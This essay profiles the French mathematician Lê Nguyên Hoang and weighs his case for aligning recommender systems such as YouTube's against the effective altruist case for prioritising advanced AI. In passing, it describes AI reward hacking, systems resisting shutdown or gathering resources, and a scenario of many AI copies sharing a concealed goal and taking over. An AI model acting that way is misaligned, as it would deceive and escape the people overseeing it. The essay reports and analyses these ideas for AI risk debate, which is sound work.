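# Lê Nguyên Hoang, Science4All and effective altruism in France

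## Who Hoang is and how he is tied to effective altruism

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician who explains science in French on his YouTube channel, Science4All, and researches the security of artificial intelligence (AI). He also co-founded Tournesol, a non-profit project whose contributors compare videos and say which ones deserve a wider audience. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In 2019 and 2020, Hoang wrote for the movement's online forum, where he argued that the algorithms already choosing what people watch and read should take priority over more powerful future AI.

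### From game theory to Tournesol

Hoang graduated from the École Polytechnique in France, took a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal and then held a postdoctoral post at MIT. His doctoral work was on game theory and fair scheduling, according to DeepEnrich, a site that compiles professional profiles. Part of it concerned mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result. He used some of these ideas to try to schedule work shifts fairly from employees' stated preferences. A similar problem came up years later in Tournesol, for which Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (*Tournesol*, 2021) wanted a scoring method that gives contributors no reason to misstate their preferences.

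Science4All dates from 2012. In *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, his author page on the early website, Hoang describes a collection of popular science articles with 400 visits a day, to which he had begun to add videos. By 2020 the channel had more than 165,000 subscribers, according to AMLD, a machine learning conference at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Undated show notes for the French podcast *Le Futurologue*, reproduced by My Podcast Data, give 240,000 subscribers and 19 million views. These figures should date from April 2023 or later, because the notes name Hoang as head of a company he started that month. The Amsterdam institute Waag recommends the videos for their account of recommendation algorithms and, in *Science4All*, considers them more technically ambitious than most French-language material on AI.

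Hoang worked at EPFL from 2016 to 2022. Télécom Paris, his present employer, lists him as a postdoc there, while the 2020 conference biography calls him a science communicator. He seems to have been both. He ran ZettaBytes, a YouTube channel about the computer science school's research, and published on machine learning with faulty or hostile data. El Mahdi El Mhamdi co-authored much of the work discussed below with him. EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* reports that El Mhamdi had recently finished a doctorate there and studied the robustness of distributed learning systems.

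Tournesol grew out of the same surroundings. The 2021 paper that introduced it has sixteen authors. Fifteen listed the Tournesol Association, in Switzerland, as an affiliation, and six listed EPFL. Hoang became the association's president. In April 2023 he also co-founded Calicarpa, a company that sells training and advice on the security of machine learning systems. The 2024 version of *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), which describes the software behind Tournesol's scores, also lists the company as based in Switzerland.

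He is now based in France, where he has been an assistant professor in the cybersecurity and cryptography team at Télécom Paris, an engineering school, since 2026. He studies how malicious actors can poison recommendation algorithms and AI agents, and how to build algorithms that respect democratic norms. He also sits on the AI ethics committee of the telecoms company Orange. Télécom Paris describes his years in entrepreneurship as coming before this appointment, so it is unclear whether he still runs Calicarpa. His research still involves Tournesol. In February 2026 he co-authored *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how best to ask people for their preferences, listing the association as his affiliation.

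### What effective altruists compare

Effective altruists begin by comparing problems, such as global health and the risks of AI, to decide where to work or give. They call these problems *cause areas* and judge each by its *scale* (how big it is), *tractability* (how far effort can solve it) and *neglectedness* (how few people already work on it). A disease that kills many people, responds to a cheap drug and attracts little money does well on all three.

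Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their giving. They also note that many critics have disparaged the movement for its moral philosophy and what they see as its conservative politics.

Many effective altruists also hold some form of *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. This view leads easily to a concern with *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. If very many people could live in the future, slightly reducing such a risk may matter more than greatly benefiting people alive today. This reasoning helped add AI to the movement's causes, alongside malaria. *Effective Altruism* (2026), an article in the French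 futures studies review Futuribles, sums up the change in its subtitle, "From Philanthropy to Technological Governance".

Longtermists are most concerned about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people want it to. The word came into use largely for future systems, but it also fits present ones, and Hoang applied it to *recommender systems*, the algorithms that choose which videos, posts or products each user is shown. His standard example is YouTube's.

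### The movement in France

Altruisme Efficace France is the movement's national association. Several organisations around it deal with AI. EffiSciences promotes research on the world's major problems, and one of its board members, an AI safety researcher, has appeared on *Le Futurologue*. ML4Good runs training camps for people who want to work on AI safety. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) is a French AI safety centre.

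A person can work with any of the last three without being an effective altruist, since worrying about advanced AI does not require sharing the movement's views on giving or future generations. The same caution applies to Hoang. Tournesol is a separate association with its own purpose, and several of his early contacts with effective altruism came through Lausanne or an international English-language forum, so they are weak evidence about the movement in France.

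### The forum account and the book

In April 2024, Hoang's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, len.hoang.lnh, listed four posts. In one he announced a book on AI safety, and in another, "Short-Term AI Alignment as a Priority Cause" (2020), he argued for putting recommender systems first. The other two were "Quantum computing concerns?" and "Google's ethics is alarming". In his profile, he describes himself as a doctor of mathematics, an AI alignment and safety researcher, a "Bayesian" (someone who treats belief as a matter of probability) and a science YouTuber, but does not declare any allegiance to effective altruism.

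He also commented on other people's posts. He praised one about aligning recommender systems, but told its writers that they had probably understated the scale and neglectedness of the problem and overstated its tractability. Anyone can open a forum account, so having one proves little. His comments are better evidence of engagement, because in them he accepted the movement's three tests and disputed how others had applied them.

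The book ties Hoang even more closely to effective altruism, since he and El Mhamdi let forum readers change it. In 2019, shortly before the manuscript was due on 30 September, they posted a chapter-by-chapter summary and asked for comments. Their working title was "AI kills", with a subtitle about the "fabulous enterprise" of making AI robustly beneficial. "AI kills" referred to the third chapter's claim that attention-maximising recommender systems had already caused deaths as a side effect, by spreading anti-vaccine material and the stigmatisation of minorities in Myanmar.

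They admitted that the title was clickbait. They wanted a large readership, partly so that AI ethics would spread faster through companies, and they expected many people to misuse the phrase. They thought three minutes would be enough to explain it to a calm person. They had already heard the opposite view from people in the movement and shared one of their worries, that the book might turn AI safety into a "political debacle" in which subtle ideas would be torn apart.

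The first reader to object at length argued that a quieter title would attract fewer readers, but that they would probably be better informed and readier for a sober discussion. The reader also thought it would make the public debate less likely to become confused and partisan. The same reader doubted that AI safety needed to become a topic in companies that do no AI research, and thought that the field mostly needed academic talent.

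Hoang answered that targeted conversations with academics are better but may not scale. He had given many public talks and found it easy to raise the book's concerns with all sorts of audiences, though he did "greatly fear" what the media might do. He mentioned that the first chapter apologised for the title, but conceded that only people who opened the book would see the apology.

A second reader replied that this did not justify the title. Hoang then conceded, "You (and others) have convinced us." EDP Sciences published the book as *Le fabuleux chantier pour rendre l'intelligence artificielle robustement bénéfique*, and the authors launched it at EPFL on 28 November 2019.

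One reader who liked Hoang's videos thought the summary treated AI too much like a person and left out the good it already does. Hoang called this fair and said the authors should probably add something about personification. Another reader warned that a popular book describing an AI race as inevitable might help bring one about. That worry made particular sense in Hoang's case because he expected his YouTube audience to be the core readership, so a careless phrase would have reached people well beyond the forum.

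The book's argument also drew partly on writers whom effective altruists read. The authors took up "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. They borrowed the phrase "philosophy with a deadline" from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their suggestions to readers in the last chapter ranged from funding research to learning machine learning, and included following the forum and 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice based on effective altruism.

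### Contact or membership

The most direct evidence that Hoang counted himself an effective altruist is one word in the 2019 book announcement, where he and his co-author reported that the title had been questioned "especially by other EAs". "EA" is the usual short form for an effective altruist, and "other" includes the two of them. The evidence is slight, because it is an aside in a post that two people signed, but the wording is their own and fits the rest of what they did that autumn. It applies only to 2019 and does not show that he held a paid post or a board seat, which would be stronger evidence.

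Hoang's Swiss connections include a discussion group in Lausanne and the *Robustly Beneficial* podcast, which he began in 2020 with El Mhamdi and Louis Faucon, later a co-author of the Tournesol paper. The podcast was named after the phrase that had replaced "AI kills" on the cover. The group and the podcast belonged to the same circle of researchers that produced Tournesol, but neither makes Hoang part of an effective altruist organisation in France.

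By 2021 existential risk had a modest place in his published work. The Tournesol paper lists nineteen leading concerns about algorithms, beginning with cyberbullying and ending with existential risk, but is mainly about how to collect trustworthy human judgments. This could reflect the view he had expressed on the forum, where he wanted work on present systems partly for the sake of later ones, or it could equally reflect a waning interest in the movement. A list in a technical paper is not enough evidence to tell which.

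In 2024 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French organisation CeSIA thanked Hoang in a post about AI risk. This is good evidence that the two men had been in touch, but writers also thank their critics, so it is weak evidence that they agreed.

The other contact was with *Le Futurologue*, which has interviewed Hoang at least twice. A chapter list that appears to come from an episode with him on polarisation, conspiracy theories and Bitcoin has an entry for effective altruism directly after one for transhumanism. In another episode, the host asked about the point on which Hoang and many effective altruists had come to disagree: "super AI" versus recommendation AI, why one should concentrate on the second, when human-level AI would arrive, and whether to pause AI development. The headings give the host's questions but not Hoang's replies. His forum posts of 2019 and 2020 are no substitute, because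 he wrote them before ChatGPT was released and several years before he took his current job.

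## Hoang's case for aligning recommender systems first

Hoang thought AGI was likely enough to be extremely worrying, but he believed alignment work should begin with YouTube's recommender system. He set out this view in the 2019 book, a February 2020 forum post and comments on other people's posts.

### *Le Fabuleux Chantier*

El Mhamdi and Hoang based the book on three theses: making AI beneficial is urgent, doing so is a huge challenge, and people with all sorts of talents should therefore get the best possible conditions for helping. The third thesis was the book's main point. The people they had in mind included psychologists, economists, jurists, investors and managers as well as programmers.

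Their argument for urgency begins with the influence recommender systems already have and the side effects, including addiction, polarisation and "pandemics of anger". They doubt that anyone can slow AI down much, because money, politics and its benefits in fields like healthcare and energy drive it forward. Human-level AI appears only in the sixth chapter, where they put its probability by 2025 at 1% or more. They add that the case for urgency does not depend on this estimate.

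To explain why the job is hard, they used ideas that AI safety researchers had mostly developed with AGI in mind. They picture an influential AI as a system that chooses whatever actions seem likely to bring it the most reward over time, so a lot depends on the reward. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Reward hacking* is the machine version, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, a system can be highly intelligent whatever its goal, so intelligence alone will not make it benevolent. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources or protection from shutdown.

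In an undated comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Hoang explained how this could work at YouTube. If the company wants to keep users engaged, its algorithm might learn that people who click on a conspiracy video tend to stay longer, and so recommend more of these videos even if nobody at the company intended it. Hoang noted that this could happen even if the algorithm only learned from past examples. YouTube is therefore a good example of reward hacking but a poorer one of instrumental convergence, which matters mainly for systems that plan.

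El Mhamdi and Hoang treat the control problem similarly. They respond to the worry that nobody could switch off an AGI by saying that hardly anyone could switch off YouTube's recommender now, since that would take the agreement of much of the company's board. They also argue that an off switch might be a flaw, because a hacker could use it, or an engineer who was tired, drunk or being blackmailed. EPFL quotes El Mhamdi making a looser comparison to the millions of people who cannot turn off their smartphones. But the obstacles at YouTube are commercial and human, while the usual fear about AGI is that the system itself would resist being switched off.

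The parallel is closer when they ask what goal an AI should have. They discuss voting and the Moral Machine, an online experiment about moral dilemmas, but side with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition because participants are not a fair sample and their moral judgments are often inconsistent. They also separate preferences (what we want) from volitions (what we would want to want). Recommender systems already face this difficulty. A click at midnight records a preference, but it is much harder to find out what the person would have wanted to watch on reflection.

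### From information to every cause

In the 2020 post, Hoang argued that algorithms now controlled the flow of information and that the problems effective altruists care about depend on information, so aligning the largest algorithms would help with all of them. He thought that a handful of algorithms controlled this flow more than all humans combined, and that YouTube's had the most control. He wanted to persuade readers whether or not they worried about AGI.

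He began with health, arguing that recommendations shape daily habits and that a better system could encourage exercise, healthy eating and vaccination. It could also introduce viewers to the principles of cognitive behavioural therapy, or encourage those in need to see a psychiatrist. Donors could learn about charities such as the Malaria Consortium.

On animals, Hoang thought most people did not know what industrial farming involves. He thought recommendations might introduce them to people trying meat substitutes, encourage young biologists to develop these products, and make cultivated meat more acceptable. He had raised this with Ed Winters, a vegan activist on YouTube, who agreed that the algorithm seemed to control most of the views his videos received.

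Hoang thought improving critical thinking would take more than giving people better facts. He mentioned that better-informed Republicans are more likely to deny climate change, perhaps because knowledge makes people better at lying to themselves. Social media make this worse by rewarding people with likes for being offensive or sarcastic. An aligned algorithm could instead connect people with communities that value intellectual honesty.

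The argument's main weakness is that a cause can depend on information without being short of it. Hoang recognized this when he set aside AI diagnosis from photographs, which he found exciting, because alignment was not the bottleneck there. But he did not apply the same test to farming or charity. One reader asked whether Facebook would need "alignment" at all to make its users healthier, or only some changes to its algorithm. Others wanted a comparison with other causes, or asked whose values an aligned recommender would serve.

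### Hoang's figures

Hoang wrote that YouTube had 2 billion users, who watched a billion hours of video a day, and that 70% of this came from recommendations. That works out to an average of 30 minutes a day per user, including 21 minutes of recommended videos.

The result assumes that the 70% applies to viewing time. Hoang used it that way in the post, but in their summary of the book, El Mhamdi and Hoang apply it to the number of views. Recommended videos may be longer or shorter than others, so 70% of views may not be 70% of viewing time. *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, a later LessWrong post to which Hoang contributed, traces the figure to a 2017 estimate by YouTube and applies it to hours. Even if the 70% does apply to time, 21 minutes is the time people spent on recommended videos, and the algorithm changed less of their viewing than that. Someone who clicks on a recommended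 football clip might otherwise have searched for one.

His other calculation concerns measles, which killed 140,000 people in 2018, according to the World Health Organization. He wrote that if better information could have prevented only 10% of these deaths, aligned recommendations could save tens of thousands of lives. But 10% is 14,000 deaths. Saving even 20,000 lives in a year would require preventing about 14%, although two years at his rate would save 28,000. The 10% is also an assumption. Better recommendations could have prevented a death only if the child could have had the vaccine and the recommendations would have changed the parents' minds.

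For charity he gave a much wider range, from thousands to hundreds of thousands of lives, and no calculation.

### Practice for AGI

Hoang wrote at the end of the post that his main reason for caring so much about short-term alignment was that he saw it as the most effective way to raise the probability of aligning AGI. He also complained of a sort of contempt within effective altruism for short-term work, which he thought had led the movement to neglect something useful for its own long-term aims.

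An aligned recommender could show people more about long-term risks and help make the subject respectable, but Hoang put more weight on recruitment. He expected AGI alignment to need thousands of scholars and professionals, if not hundreds of thousands, and he found it much easier to interest scientists, managers and politicians in existing algorithms.

Commenting as len.hoang.lnh on another post about recommender systems, Hoang reported that he had talked to people in healthcare, education, the media and AI safety, among other fields. He said that after about half an hour, essentially all of them admitted they had overlooked the problem. Some of them may have been polite, though, and admitting this doesn't mean they would work on recommender systems, let alone move on to AGI afterwards.

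In the same comment he called recommender systems a "perfect practice playground" for alignment research, advocacy and policing. He thought they might even be harder to align than AGI, because researchers would have to get the objective right without an AGI to help them. They would also have to deal with people who game the system, such as video makers who adjust their work to exploit each new version of a platform's algorithm.

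Practice on recommender systems helps with AGI only if the two problems are hard for similar reasons. Video makers who game an algorithm are not much like an AGI that deceives its developers, but the political difficulties are more similar. Hoang thought that people too often imagined AGI as a system they would design, when persuading the leading companies to align theirs could be just as hard. He and El Mhamdi had made the same distinction in the book, between making beneficial AIs and making AIs beneficial. Anyone who learned how to get a company to change a profitable recommender would know something useful about getting it to change a more powerful system.

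### Three arguments for effective altruists

In a later comment, also posted as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang gave what he called three "classical EA" arguments for taking recommender systems very seriously. The comment mentions OpenAI's language model GPT-3, so it dates from mid-2020 at the earliest.

Hoang started from the orthogonality thesis. If an AI's danger does not depend on its purpose, both an AI built to make paperclips and one built to recommend videos could be dangerous. He concluded that people who worry about AGI should worry about the most sophisticated maximising algorithms. He believed these were recommender systems, because companies had put far more money and computing power into them than into GPT-3, and he thought this might remain true.

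The orthogonality thesis is a reply to people who dismiss recommenders because their task looks trivial, but it is no reason to expect a recommender to become an AGI. Hoang's argument for that depended on his claim about money and computing power, which a comparison with a 2020 model cannot support for later years. It also depended on recommenders being the right kind of system. Hoang thought the most important properties of an algorithm were the quality of its model of the world and its ability to plan for the long term. He called YouTube's algorithm "already quite 'general'" because, he said, it handled sound, images, text, translation and planning. The range of its tasks does not show whether it plans in the sense that matters for AGI.

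Hoang took his next argument from Yudkowsky, who had warned that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. YouTube was receiving 500 hours of new video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day, which one person would need about 82 years to watch without a break. Hoang argued that since nobody can inspect what YouTube's algorithm learns from, people who call it unsophisticated may be concluding too early that they understand it.

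This is a good reason for caution, but it applies equally to any AI trained on more data than people can inspect. To justify putting recommender systems first, Hoang would also have to argue that people misunderstand them more than other AI, or that mistakes about them do more harm.

Hoang's third argument relies on *risk factors*, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for things that make an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing one themselves. Hoang imagined a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19 during which everybody was preoccupied with political scandals. He thought recommender systems could cause people to neglect many problems at once by diverting the attention of billions, including the brightest. He also cited Bill Gates, who had published 450 YouTube videos and seemed to take the battle for attention seriously. The videos are good evidence that Gates wanted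 an audience, but not that he considered reforming the algorithm a priority.

This argument works even if no recommender ever becomes an AGI, but it requires that recommenders distract people more than what they would otherwise look at. Newspapers can also draw attention away from a pandemic by covering a scandal. The size of the effect also matters. In his LessWrong comment, Hoang suggested that radicalising videos could raise international tensions and so the risk of nuclear war, but he granted that this "may not be the most dramatic increase in existential risk". A small increase can be worth preventing, but that alone does not justify putting recommender systems ahead of work on a larger risk.

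### From Google to *La dictature des algorithmes*

Hoang announced a new video in the forum post *Google's ethics is alarming*, which is undated but mentions the Capitol riot of January 2021. He accused Google of investing massively in AI performance while targeting employees who raised ethical concerns. He expected the company to deploy its algorithms worldwide before any internal safety or ethical tests and with no possibility of an external audit. He called this a "worst-case scenario" for AI safety and wrote that even effective altruists vastly neglected it.

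Several readers objected to Hoang's statement that Google had fired Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher. One replied that, according to Google, she had said she would resign unless the company met certain conditions, which included naming everyone whom managers had consulted about a paper of hers. The reader thought that Hoang should at least have mentioned this, even if he believed Google was lying.

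Another reader listed more omissions from the video. Google had wanted the paper to mention research on reducing the problems it described. Gebru had told colleagues to stop writing documents for diversity initiatives because she did not think they made a difference. Google also alleged that a second researcher, Dr. Mitchell, had shared company correspondence with outsiders.

The objections weaken Hoang's evidence that Google was punishing its critics. They do less to weaken his concern about oversight, because a company that can deploy an algorithm worldwide without an outside audit raises the same problem whether it fired Gebru or accepted her resignation.

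Hoang's views on AGI are clearest in *Pathways*, a LessWrong post of 25 September 2021 (Hoang, 2021). Google had announced a "general purpose intelligence system", and Hoang asked readers to put probabilities on several questions, which he also answered himself.

| Question in *Pathways* | Hoang | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Will Google develop the first AGI? | 20% | 11 readers, from 15% to 39% |
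| Will there be human-level AI by 2025? | 40% | 5 readers, from 20% to 70% |
| Can a recommendation algorithm become AGI? | 99% | 7 readers at 15% or less, 4 at 95% or more |
| If YouTube's does, will it be an existential threat? | 95% | 14 readers, from 66% to 99% |
| Should AGI safety focus on the short term, say before 2025? | 90% | 8 readers, from 80% to 99% |

Only a few readers chose to answer. Nearly all of them thought that a YouTube AGI would be dangerous, but they split over whether there could be one, and nobody chose a number between 15% and 95%. Hoang asked the doubters whether they rejected the orthogonality thesis. One commenter gave two other reasons for doubt, both compatible with the thesis. The commenter argued that training on video names and viewing statistics would not reward clever planning in the physical world until the system was already generally intelligent. The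 commenter also said that the people who train recommenders are not trying to build AGI and would stop adding resources once progress levelled off.

The high answers on short-term work support Hoang less than they seem to, because the question was about when AGI safety should concentrate its efforts. Someone who expects AGI soon could answer 99% without caring about YouTube.

Hoang also made the case to other audiences. In a 2021 article in *Revue Médecine et Philosophie*, he, Faucon and El Mhamdi presented recommendation algorithms as a neglected opportunity for public health. He also wrote a science-fiction novel with a doctor friend, *SmartPoop 1.0*, about a start-up that diagnoses illness by analysing excrement. In each chapter the product has unwanted side effects, mostly tragic, which the founders must put right. Hoang described the novel as a way to illustrate his concerns about very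 powerful algorithms, "from governance to alignment".

Hoang and Fourquet returned to recommender systems in *La dictature des algorithmes* (2024). In a description dated March 2024, the publisher calls these algorithms "dangerous for humanity" and the century's great challenge for civilisation. The publisher blames the multinationals and authoritarian states that control them for weakening democracy and human rights, and calls for more democratic algorithms. The description mentions neither AGI nor effective altruism, but this is weak evidence that Hoang had changed his mind about either, because publishers write descriptions to sell books.

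No statement by Hoang about effective altruism or longtermism from 2022 to 2026 was found in Science4All videos, podcasts or written texts. He may well have discussed them in his answers to *Le Futurologue*. His known complaints about the movement's priorities date from 2020 and 2021, and his known probability estimates for human-level AI date from 2019 and 2021.

The later source closest to Hoang's case is *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, which seems to be the 2024 post in which Segerie thanked him. The author calls recommendation AI an "existential risk amplifier" and argues that bad recommendations could misinform politicians, who could then make catastrophic decisions about advanced AI. This is close to Hoang's argument about risk factors, but the author suggests the work mainly to people who expect powerful AI to be more than ten years away. Hoang set no such condition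 in 2021, when he put the chance of human-level AI arriving within about four years at 40%.

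## The effective altruist case for putting advanced AI first

80,000 Hours has ranked the risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. It sets out its reasons most fully in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article by Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) on its website.

### Control, people and time

Fenwick and Qureshi expect companies to build systems that pursue long-term goals, understand their own situation and far outperform today's AI, because such systems would be very profitable. Developers train a model rather than program its behaviour line by line, so they cannot reliably choose its goals. Whatever its goal, such a system might have reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Hoang and El Mhamdi took up this idea, called instrumental convergence, in their book. In one scenario, companies run hundreds of millions of copies of a roughly human-level AI worker, all with the same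 concealed goal.

An AI takeover would differ from the harms Hoang attributes to YouTube mainly because nobody could undo it. A company can change a bad recommender, even if it is reluctant to. Fenwick and Qureshi argue that if people lost control to vastly more capable systems, they would lose it permanently, even if they survived. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, sees AI safety as a question of who guides the future, and thinks people would probably survive a takeover. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he put the chance of the species outlasting this century after an AI takeover at over 50%, and perhaps 80%.

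Estimates of the risk vary enormously. 80,000 Hours cites a 2021 report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose reviewers put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 anywhere from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A group of forecasters with strong track records first estimated 0.3%, then raised this to 1% after discussing the arguments. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% for an outcome as bad as human extinction. Fenwick and Qureshi think even 1% is worth taking very seriously. That is reasonable given the size of the loss, but anyone who finds the lowest estimates more plausible would have to rank AI much lower.

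The case also depends on how few people work on the problem. 80,000 Hours counted about 300 people reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2022. By 2025 it thought there were a few thousand, about as many as work for the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* counts around 1,000 people in alignment and control alone. These are small numbers for a problem that might end in extinction, but the field has grown several times over in a few years, and each new recruit probably adds less than the early ones did.

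80,000 Hours thinks AGI could arrive within the next decade, and since April 2025 it has concentrated on the transition to a world with AGI. The organisation acknowledges that AI would stand out less as a priority without its views on AGI, existential risk and future generations. But someone who cared only about people alive today and expected AGI as soon as 2030 could plausibly still rank AI first. The ranking therefore depends less on longtermism, and more on when AGI arrives, than critics of the movement might suppose.

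*Longtermists should work on AI*, a forum post, goes further and rejects spreading effort across several causes, on the grounds that no other cause has such large upsides and downsides. But 80,000 Hours wants some people to work on other problems, because returns fall as more people enter a field.

CeSIA makes a similar case in France, mostly in terms of regulation. Its director, Segerie, gave a talk in February 2026 on the race towards superintelligence and the widening gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it, according to ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026). In May, CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* compared AI companies to banks that had used their own statistical models to set their capital requirements. CeSIA wants to spend the next 18 months building the capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones, including evaluations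 that do not depend on a company's goodwill. Hoang had made much the same complaint about Google in 2021, objecting that nobody outside the company could audit its algorithms.

### The comparison Hoang left out

In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, Hoang (2020) called his subject "today's greatest priority cause". The main objection on the forum was that he had shown why recommender systems matter but had not compared them with other causes. The reader who raised it wanted either a direct comparison or a common scale, such as the movement's three tests. This reader also questioned some of Hoang's examples, arguing that health workers in poor countries already have well-known solutions that do not require a better YouTube, and that campaigns aimed at companies might do more for farm animals than changing what people watch.

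Replying as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang applied the three tests. He thought the problem was at least as large in scale as any other cause, because recommendations affect all of them. He called alignment extremely neglected in academia and industry, and short-term alignment greatly neglected within effective altruism. He found tractability harder to estimate, but Google, Facebook and Twitter had recently taken steps towards more ethical algorithms, which suggested they might take more. He thought a near-perfect recommender was "way out of reach", because building one would essentially mean solving AGI safety, but that many small tweaks could help greatly.

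Hoang admitted that the impact of recommender systems was very hard to quantify, but offered a 2013 Facebook experiment as evidence that it could be large. Facebook removed 10% of posts with negative content from some users' feeds, and 10% of posts with positive content from others'. After a week, the first group was posting more positive content and the second more negative. Hoang stressed that the change was minimal, and that an aligned recommender could rearrange the whole feed for much longer than a week.

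The experiment shows that a feed can affect what people post, but not how many lives better recommendations would save, so a donor still could not compare work on recommendations with malaria nets. Hoang's answer on scale has a similar problem, because an algorithm can affect every cause and still make so little difference to each that direct work on one of them does more good.

He also mentioned that an earlier post had tried to rate recommender systems on the common scale, and he took the low confidence reported for its figures as a sign of how neglected the problem was. But low confidence can also mean that a problem is hard to measure, however many people study it.

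### Vendrov and Nixon's estimates

The other post, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), won a forum prize. They proposed that effective altruists, especially those with computer science or product design skills, should work on making recommendations match what users value. They thought the strongest argument for this work was that it would help with AGI. Recommender systems have billions of users to learn from and constantly face attacks from powerful organisations, so researchers could test ideas on them much faster than on imagined future systems.

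They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on recommender systems, or 100 million years of use every year. If alignment made that time 1% better, the gain would be a million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year, each equivalent to one year in full health. They thought that adding about 100 people, which would double the number working directly on the problem, could solve a large part of it within a few years.

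Vendrov and Nixon borrowed figures from 80,000 Hours for the effect on AGI. 80,000 Hours valued the whole problem at 3 billion QALYs a year and thought that doubling the $10 million then spent on it annually would reduce the risk by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of AGI alignment, and from this they estimated that work on recommenders would reduce AI risk by 0.01% to 0.1%.

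They then converted everything to 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale. Recommender systems scored 20 to 23 for their direct harm and 23 to 26 for their effect on AI risk, compared with 20 for climate change and 27 for AI risk itself. Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

The two kinds of AI work have similar scores, but their estimated benefits differ by a factor of ten to a hundred. Reducing a problem worth 3 billion QALYs a year by 0.01% to 0.1% would be worth 300,000 to 3 million QALYs, while doubling the direct work on AGI would be worth 30 million. The costs are similar, since $10 million would pay for 100 people at $100,000 each.

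Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion without a calculation. He commented that people mainly concerned about AGI should do whatever best addressed AGI alignment, and he did not expect that to be work on recommender systems. He added that some AGI research needs the same skills as recommender work, so personal fit would not usually change the answer. Shah also questioned the evidence of harm, which Vendrov later agreed was weak.

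Vendrov and Nixon's case would be much stronger if aligning recommenders had more in common with aligning AGI. They could imagine that solving the first problem would solve only 0.1% of the second, or as much as 90%. At 90%, work on recommenders would reduce AI risk almost as much as direct work, and would also benefit users. They also saw a danger for AGI safety, because people who came to trust well-behaved recommenders might hand more decisions to AI, even though the same methods could fail on more capable systems.

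In a comment on their post, Hoang said he thought they had underrated the problem's scale, since YouTube had more views than Google had searches and repeated exposure shapes what people think and want. He thought they had also underrated its neglectedness, because few people noticed *mute news*, his term for important problems that recommendations crowd out. But he thought they had overrated its tractability, because video makers respond to every change in an algorithm.

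The first two corrections strengthen the case for working on recommender systems, while the last weakens it. Hoang did not quantify them, so it is unclear from his comment whether the total should rise or fall. If recommenders are harder to align than AGI, as he suggested, their low tractability could cancel much of what he added for scale.

Vendrov and Nixon had a different worry about neglectedness, which was that companies would adopt aligned recommenders once researchers had shown them to be practical and profitable. They thought altruists could only make this happen sooner. Their median estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could speed it up by three years. Hoang was less confident that companies would act without outside pressure.

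### Where effective altruists disagree

Segerie has worked on both sides of the question. His 2024 post on recommendation AI, to which Hoang contributed, describes how bad recommendations could misinform politicians and lead to catastrophic decisions about advanced AI. He cited a report by the UN's climate panel as important news that people missed, writing that it got no visibility when it came out at the same time as Lionel Messi's transfer to Paris Saint-Germain.

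Segerie asked why most of the harms he listed mattered for AGI safety. He did not want democracy to deteriorate in countries that were moving towards AGI, and he thought international tension could encourage an AI race. He called the public's and policymakers' ignorance of AI risks "a huge bottleneck". He said he didn't think organised propaganda was that important for AGI safety.

He recommended work on recommendation algorithms to people whose timelines were longer than ten years, because changes to the algorithms would need time to affect society. He also argued that even if AI had a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, improving society would be worthwhile in the other 80% of cases. This is true, but it also applies to malaria nets, so it isn't a particular reason to choose recommendation algorithms.

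In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill has since asked the movement to help society through the arrival of AGI in more ways than AI safety usually covers. His list of causes includes "AI-driven persuasion and epistemic disruption", meaning damage to people's ability to find out what is true. He suggested that perhaps 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on causes outside its usual ones, rising to 30% or more.

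Hoang's subject, algorithmic recommendation, differs somewhat from AI persuasion. YouTube's algorithm chooses among videos that other people have made, while a chatbot can argue with one person at a time. But both can affect what voters believe, so an effective altruist who accepts AI persuasion as a cause would have trouble rejecting recommendation as the wrong sort of problem.

Others appear to agree with MacAskill. At a summit on existential security in February 2026, he asked participants to rank causes, and AI's impact on "epistemics, coordination and decision-making" tied for third, behind misaligned AI and the use of AI to concentrate human power but ahead of biological risks. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not representative. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) also extended the group's coverage beyond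 misaligned AI. The current list includes AI tools that could improve humanity's decisions, but it has no separate entry for recommender systems.

### Timelines

In 2019, Hoang and El Mhamdi estimated the probability of human-level AI by 2025 at 1% or more. By the end of 2025, no AI matched people across most intellectual tasks, as one would expect from an estimate near 1%. Hoang's 2021 estimate of 40% was much bolder, but one miss at 40% is weak evidence that he was wrong to give it.

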